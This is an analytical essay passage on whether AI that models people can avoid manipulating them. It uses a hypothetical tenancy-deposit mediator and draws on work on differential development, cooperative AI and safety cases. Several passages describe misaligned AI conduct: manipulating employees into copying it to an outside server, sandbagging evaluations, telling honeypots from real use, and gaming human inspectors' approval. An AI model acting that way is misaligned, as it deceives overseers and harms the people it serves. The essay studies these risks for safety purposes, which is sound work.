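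O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their context, for instance because a search tool had supplied it. This weakness matters more for conversation than for chemistry. Someone who wants to misuse a filtered model has to find the information first, whereas the tenant would give a mediator much of what it needed to manipulate him. Tom writes that his rent is due on Friday, that he hasn't slept and that he can't face going to court, because he hopes the mediator will take it into account.

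## What the argument implies for which capabilities to develop first

O'Brien and colleagues kept dangerous knowledge out of a model by choosing its training data. Funders and companies make a similar choice on a larger scale when they decide which technologies to fund first. If a fair mediator and a manipulative one need the same knowledge of people, it is hard to see how anyone could develop one before the other.

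### Putting protection first

Differential development means speeding up technologies that reduce a risk relative to those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version is to slow down harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce threats to humanity's survival (quoted from a 2019 paper in *Differential technological development*). *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives low-emission technologies as a case where timing matters. The paper adds that the strategy works only if someone can tell in advance which technologies will reduce a risk, and can change when those technologies arrive.

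Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself, as electronic locks did for nuclear weapons. Defensive technology protects people without changing the source of danger, as seat belts do. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. For the mediator, a trained disposition against manipulation would be safety technology, and a recogniser that warned Tom of manipulation would be defensive technology. A substitute would settle the dispute without trying to persuade him.

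One of Sandberg's clearest examples is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Researchers can finish it before anyone has a powerful quantum computer, because they don't need one to design it. Other technologies depend on earlier ones, so their order is fixed. For example, nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to make clear glass.

If P3 and P4 hold, a developer who wanted fair mediation first would have to build a listener model, and would then have most of what a manipulator needs. Delaying the listener model would delay both fair mediation and manipulation.

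Sandberg expects the strategy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and often mix good with bad. A listener model is such a technology. He also thinks a technical fix is more likely to succeed when people can judge its results by uncontroversial criteria. This makes recognisers less likely to succeed, since even the two researchers who labelled replies for DISARM often disagreed about which were manipulative.

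The developer can still choose whether to find reliable ways to train and test restraint before she sells a mediator that predicts people well, or to sell the mediator first and add restraint later. Sandberg's account of the nuclear locks suggests that adding it later is risky. The American military resented the locks, took years to install them properly and may have set the codes to all zeros. An owner who earns a fee per signature would have similar reasons to resent a restraint added after he had started collecting fees.

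### Systems that know little about people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) calls for more work on a very different strategy, which is to build artificial general intelligence that knows little about people. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. A human model is one that a system learns from what people say, do or approve of, or one that imitates how people think. The post calls for this work to continue alongside research that does use human models.

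One reason Kumar and Garrabrant give is that human models make it harder to check a system's work. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows nothing about people, it can't aim at the inspectors' approval, so a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it models people, it may have learned what inspectors like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

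Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 of every 100 designs are good and the inspectors approve 18 of those. If the AI knows nothing about people, the inspectors also approve 8 of the 80 bad designs, so 18 of the 26 approved designs (69%) are good. If the AI has learned the inspectors' habits, they might approve 48 of the bad designs while being just as careful, and then only 18 of the 66 approved designs (27%) would be good.

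Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out a human model doesn't remove the problem, because developers who reject bad-looking designs and then repair the system will gradually favour versions that fool them. But this pressure acts only when developers revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for approval every time it works on a design.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A mistake in a system that knows what people care about could do more harm than the same mistake in a system that knows only about puzzles. OpenAI's reversed reward is the kind of mistake they have in mind. And if a system protects what people value, others can try to extort it by threatening those things. They briefly mention that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer or might develop goals of its own, though they think human models make the second risk only slightly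 more likely.

They come close to P4 when they write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", where design space is the range of possible systems arranged by similarity. A system that predicts people accurately would need only a small change to use its predictions against them, and a bug could cause that change.

They conclude that developers should decide early whether to model people and, if they do, model them very well. The A/B testing tool illustrates the danger of modeling people only partially, because it learned enough about anxious tenants to exploit them without learning enough to avoid doing so.

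### What ignorance costs

The main objection to this strategy is that it gives up too much usefulness. A powerful system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each fact about what people want rules some out. If there were 1,024 possible behaviours, ten well-chosen yes-or-no facts would be enough to pick one. A system with more of these facts can be more useful and understands people better. A general rule against large side effects supplies only a few of these facts.

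Kumar and Garrabrant recognise that it is hard to keep information about people out of a task. Even their transit system is for human passengers, so it is hard to specify without mentioning them. A puzzle also contains some information about whoever designed it.

Competition makes the loss of usefulness more serious. Developers would have to forgo the most useful systems until someone had solved the problems that human models cause. That would take either strong international coordination or a single developer far enough ahead to wait.

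Keeping an AI ignorant of people may also mean overseeing it less. When people check how an AI reasons and correct it, the AI learns what satisfies them. Under MONA, for example, the mediator learns which messages its overseer approves for which tenants. Without that oversight the AI would know less about people, but it might also learn bad ways of reasoning that nobody noticed. Kumar and Garrabrant argue for dividing the effort on the grounds that researchers have neglected practical work on systems without human models. That is a good reason to fund some of this work, but it doesn't show that a developer could do without oversight.

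A commenter on the post thought the argument from design space proves too much. Suppose an analyst at a police department trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can concentrate on those. Nobody would object that her model is too close to one that commits the perfect crime.

The example shows that two systems can deal with the same subject without being dangerously close. The analyst's model can't propose a crime or carry one out, and it contains little information about how detectives work. A burglar who reversed it would learn which kinds of burglary usually go unsolved, which might help him a little. A mediator that writes new messages and predicts how Tom will react already has the parts that the police model lacks. So the commenter is right about simple predictors, but Kumar and Garrabrant's view holds for the kind of mediator that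 P2 requires.

A further objection is that an AI that doesn't know how to manipulate people may not stay that way. Suppose developers find the part of an AI that models people and switch it off. If the AI can teach itself any skill it needs, it can also teach itself to manipulate people, and it would have a reason to, because manipulation helps with almost any goal. The objection applies most clearly to an AI that pursues long-term goals and keeps learning. An AI mediator whose parameters stay fixed after training has less opportunity to rebuild the skill, although it can still learn about Tom during the conversation.

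Developers could work on the AI's motives instead, by building a detector that makes it abandon any thought of manipulating someone. This detector would also recognise manipulation, but in the AI's thoughts instead of its messages. A detector that works most of the time seems feasible, but nobody knows how to build one that always works.

### How much of the option remains

In 2019, when it still seemed possible that the most capable AI would learn mainly in simulated worlds, Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in one would be much less likely to develop models of people than an AI trained on text and video made by people. The leading language models have since learned from enormous amounts of human text. Even the small models that Kwon studied could detect whether someone wanted praise or criticism, and filtering the training data is unlikely to remove such knowledge.

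The option is still open for systems that learn from other material, such as those that prove theorems or design materials. Funders can also steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which requires no new safety technique. Neither approach helps a developer who wants to build a mediator.

She could try a weaker version of the strategy by keeping the mediator ignorant of Tom rather than of people in general. It might receive only a form with the dates, the photographs and the landlord's deductions. It then couldn't exploit his sleepless nights or his rent. But it would still know how anxious people usually react to deadlines, and it couldn't tell that Tom was anxious.

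### Skills that serve cooperation and coercion

Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how AI can help people and machines work together, face the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) points out that understanding others also means understanding their weaknesses. An agent that has learned to send messages others accept as honest is better able to lie, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats.

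They nevertheless propose the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Coercive gains may cancel out between two companies whose AI systems negotiate with each other, but not for Tom, who faces the mediator alone and hasn't gained any such skill. His own AI adviser might restore the balance, provided it didn't manipulate him either.

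Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether some skills help cooperation more than coercion. They suggest that skill at cheap talk (non-binding messages that take no resources to send) may be one, because listeners can ignore a channel that does them more harm than good. But manipulation often works because listeners don't notice the harm, so they don't know to ignore the channel.

Hardware that verifies observations is a more convincing candidate. A camera that certified when Ines took her photographs would help her prove that the carpet was already stained, and would be little use to anyone trying to frighten her.

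They also list trusted mediators. In this field, a mediator can be a third party to whom others hand over a decision, and it may not persuade anyone. For example, Tom could privately tell a program the smallest sum he would accept, and the landlord could tell it the largest sum he would pay. If Tom entered £600 and the landlord £700, the program would announce a settlement of £650. It would not need a model of the listener and would have no way to frighten Tom.

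This substitute has two weaknesses. Both sides have an incentive to misstate their figures, and there are mathematical limits on how far any rules can remove that incentive. The program also can't help if Tom wants at least £700 and the landlord will pay at most £600. One of them would then have to change his mind, and this is where a mediator's persuasive skill would be most useful.

In a talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, should avoid dangerously dual-use skills, which can serve harmful as well as good purposes, and favour skills that reliably improve social welfare. They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence and said that researchers need a rigorous way to measure it. The foundation has made such progress one of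 its funding aims. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) applies the same idea to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

Nobody has yet shown that such progress is possible for the skill of understanding other people. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the question among the topics it wants researched, and asks researchers to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. It is also funding a project by Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University, which the foundation says runs from 2025 to 2026 and aims to measure the abilities that make coercion possible. Some of those abilities are also essential for cooperation.

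*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) deals with what systems tend to do. It proposes experiments to test whether an AI cooperates because it benefits or because it values the welfare of others for its own sake. Researchers would change how much the AI gains from cooperating, for example by adding a reputation system or the prospect of meeting again. They could also change what the AI believes about the other party. To test the mediator, a researcher could tell it that Tom can't leave a review and will never use the service again. If it then began to press him about midnight, its earlier restraint had depended on its reputation.

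### Four cases

Which capabilities to develop first depends on whether an AI needs a model of manipulation to avoid it (P3), and whether being able to recognise manipulation also gives it the skill to manipulate (P4). The table shows what each combination of answers would imply.

| Does avoidance need a model? | Does recognising bring production skill? | What to advance | What to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
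| Yes | Yes | Robust dispositions and ways to test them | General mediators, and the open release of recognisers |
| Yes | No | Recognisers | Mediators that work without one |
| No | Yes | Narrow mediators | Recognisers that predict how listeners react |
| No | No | Narrow mediators and recognisers | Training that rewards persuasion alone |

If both answers are yes, a recogniser is dangerous if misused. Its developer could keep it on her own servers and limit how many drafts a customer may check for each tenant. With the invented figures used earlier, a dishonest owner limited to ten drafts would seldom find a manipulative one that worked on Tom. The limit would hardly affect an honest mediator whose drafts are manipulative 5% of the time, because it would need a third draft only once in 400 messages. But the limit wouldn't stop an owner from collecting the recogniser's answers over thousands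 of disputes and training a copy.

Avoiding manipulation then depends mostly on the AI's restraint, and developers should delay general mediators until they can test that restraint. But delay would leave Tom to deal directly with the landlord, who could also manipulate him.

If an AI needs a model of manipulation to avoid it, but learning to recognise manipulation doesn't make an AI better at producing it, then developers can build systems that recognise manipulation early and give them to everyone, as they can with quantum-safe encryption. A system that reviewed complaints using the tenant's full account of what he was thinking might be safe to share in this way.

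If instead a mediator can avoid manipulation without a model of it, but learning to recognise manipulation also brings the skill to produce it, building a recogniser would create a needless danger. The money would be better spent on sealed offers, carefully tested notices and enough human staff to handle the tenants whom a cautious mediator refers. If avoiding manipulation doesn't require a model and recognising it doesn't bring the skill to produce it, ordinary differential development works, and developers can advance narrow mediators and recognisers together.

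The same company can face more than one of these cases, because a mediator for standard deposit disputes may need to know far less about people than one that handles any dispute.

A developer who isn't sure which case she is in should consider which mistake would be worse. Withholding a harmless recogniser delays its benefits, but she can't take back a dangerous one once she publishes it. Sandberg describes how the risk of such a mistake grows as more people can act alone. Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous recogniser, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

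### Showing that a mediator is safe

Before using a mediator, its developers might have to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system won't create unacceptable risk in a particular setting. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) outline safety cases for an AI that works inside the company that built it. They fear that such an AI could, for instance, manipulate employees into copying it to an outside server. They count bribery, threats and even seemingly rational arguments as manipulation, so they use the word more broadly than most philosophers do.

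An inability argument claims that the system couldn't manipulate people even if it tried, and testers gather evidence for this by telling it to try. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example standard, 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if the system never succeeded, testers would need about 4,600 independent attempts per task to be that confident, because 0.999 raised to the power 4,603 is about 1%. Realistic attempts also need human participants. With one attempt per person, the 10,101 people in Google DeepMind's study would have been enough for only two tasks.

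If P4 holds, a capable mediator can't meet such a standard. Its work requires it to predict and change what people think about a dispute, so it would sometimes succeed if testers told it to manipulate them. Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in 2025 that inability arguments could support safety cases for then-current systems, but they expected later systems to become too capable for such arguments to work. A mediator would become too capable earlier than most systems because its developers deliberately improve the relevant skill.

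They also describe an indirect version, in which testers show that the system lacks something manipulation requires, such as long-term planning or theory of mind. They consider this version weaker because it assumes that the list of requirements is complete. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 often persuaded people while asking almost nothing about what they knew or wanted, which adds to this doubt. The mediator also doesn't need a long-term plan to frighten Tom with one sentence.

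A system might also fail the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One way to detect this is to add random noise to the system's parameters. A system that lacks a skill should get gradually worse, while one that is hiding the skill may at first improve, because the noise disrupts the hiding. Sandbagging is a particular problem here because deceiving testers about one's abilities is itself a kind of manipulation.

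The developers of the program that compares sealed offers could still make an inability argument by showing that it outputs only a sum or a failure to agree, much as a chess engine outputs only moves. For some disputes, this may be reason enough to prefer it to a more skilful mediator.

Developers of a persuasive mediator could instead argue from control, saying that safeguards such as a separate recogniser would stop any attempted manipulation. They would then have to test the safeguards on people at least as easy to manipulate as anyone who will use the mediator. The company can't know in advance which tenants will write to it, so it can't study them as it could its own employees. The test might include no one like Vera, who signed because a neutral notice reminded her of the bailiffs.

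A trustworthiness argument is that the system could manipulate people but won't try. This kind of argument fits a disposition, but Dassanayake and colleagues judge the available evidence too weak to support one for highly capable systems. Training records can show that manipulation became rarer, but the system might only have learned to hide it. Testers can also set up a honeypot, a simulated situation in which the system has a reason and an opportunity to manipulate. This works only if the system can't tell the simulation from real use, and some models can often do so already.

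Honeypots may be easier to build for a mediator than for an AI inside a laboratory. A fake employee who happens to have access to secret files might look suspicious, whereas a tenant worried about his deposit is an ordinary customer. Testers could copy the style of real disputes and vary the fee per signature, the strength of the tenant's claim and the chance that anyone will complain.

As with any test of propensity, they would also have to show that the mediator can manipulate people when told to. A trustworthiness argument therefore requires this evidence, even though it would defeat an inability argument.

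AI companies differ on whether their safety frameworks should set a threshold for this ability, meaning a level of dangerous capability at which they promise extra precautions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models, but the company considered it too poorly understood to include in its commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks and left it to other policies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The companies revise these documents often.

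A threshold like Google DeepMind's depends on what a model can do. If a fair mediator and a manipulative one used the same underlying model, both would cross the threshold at the same time, and the company would need evidence of how each tends to behave to decide which one to let Tom use.
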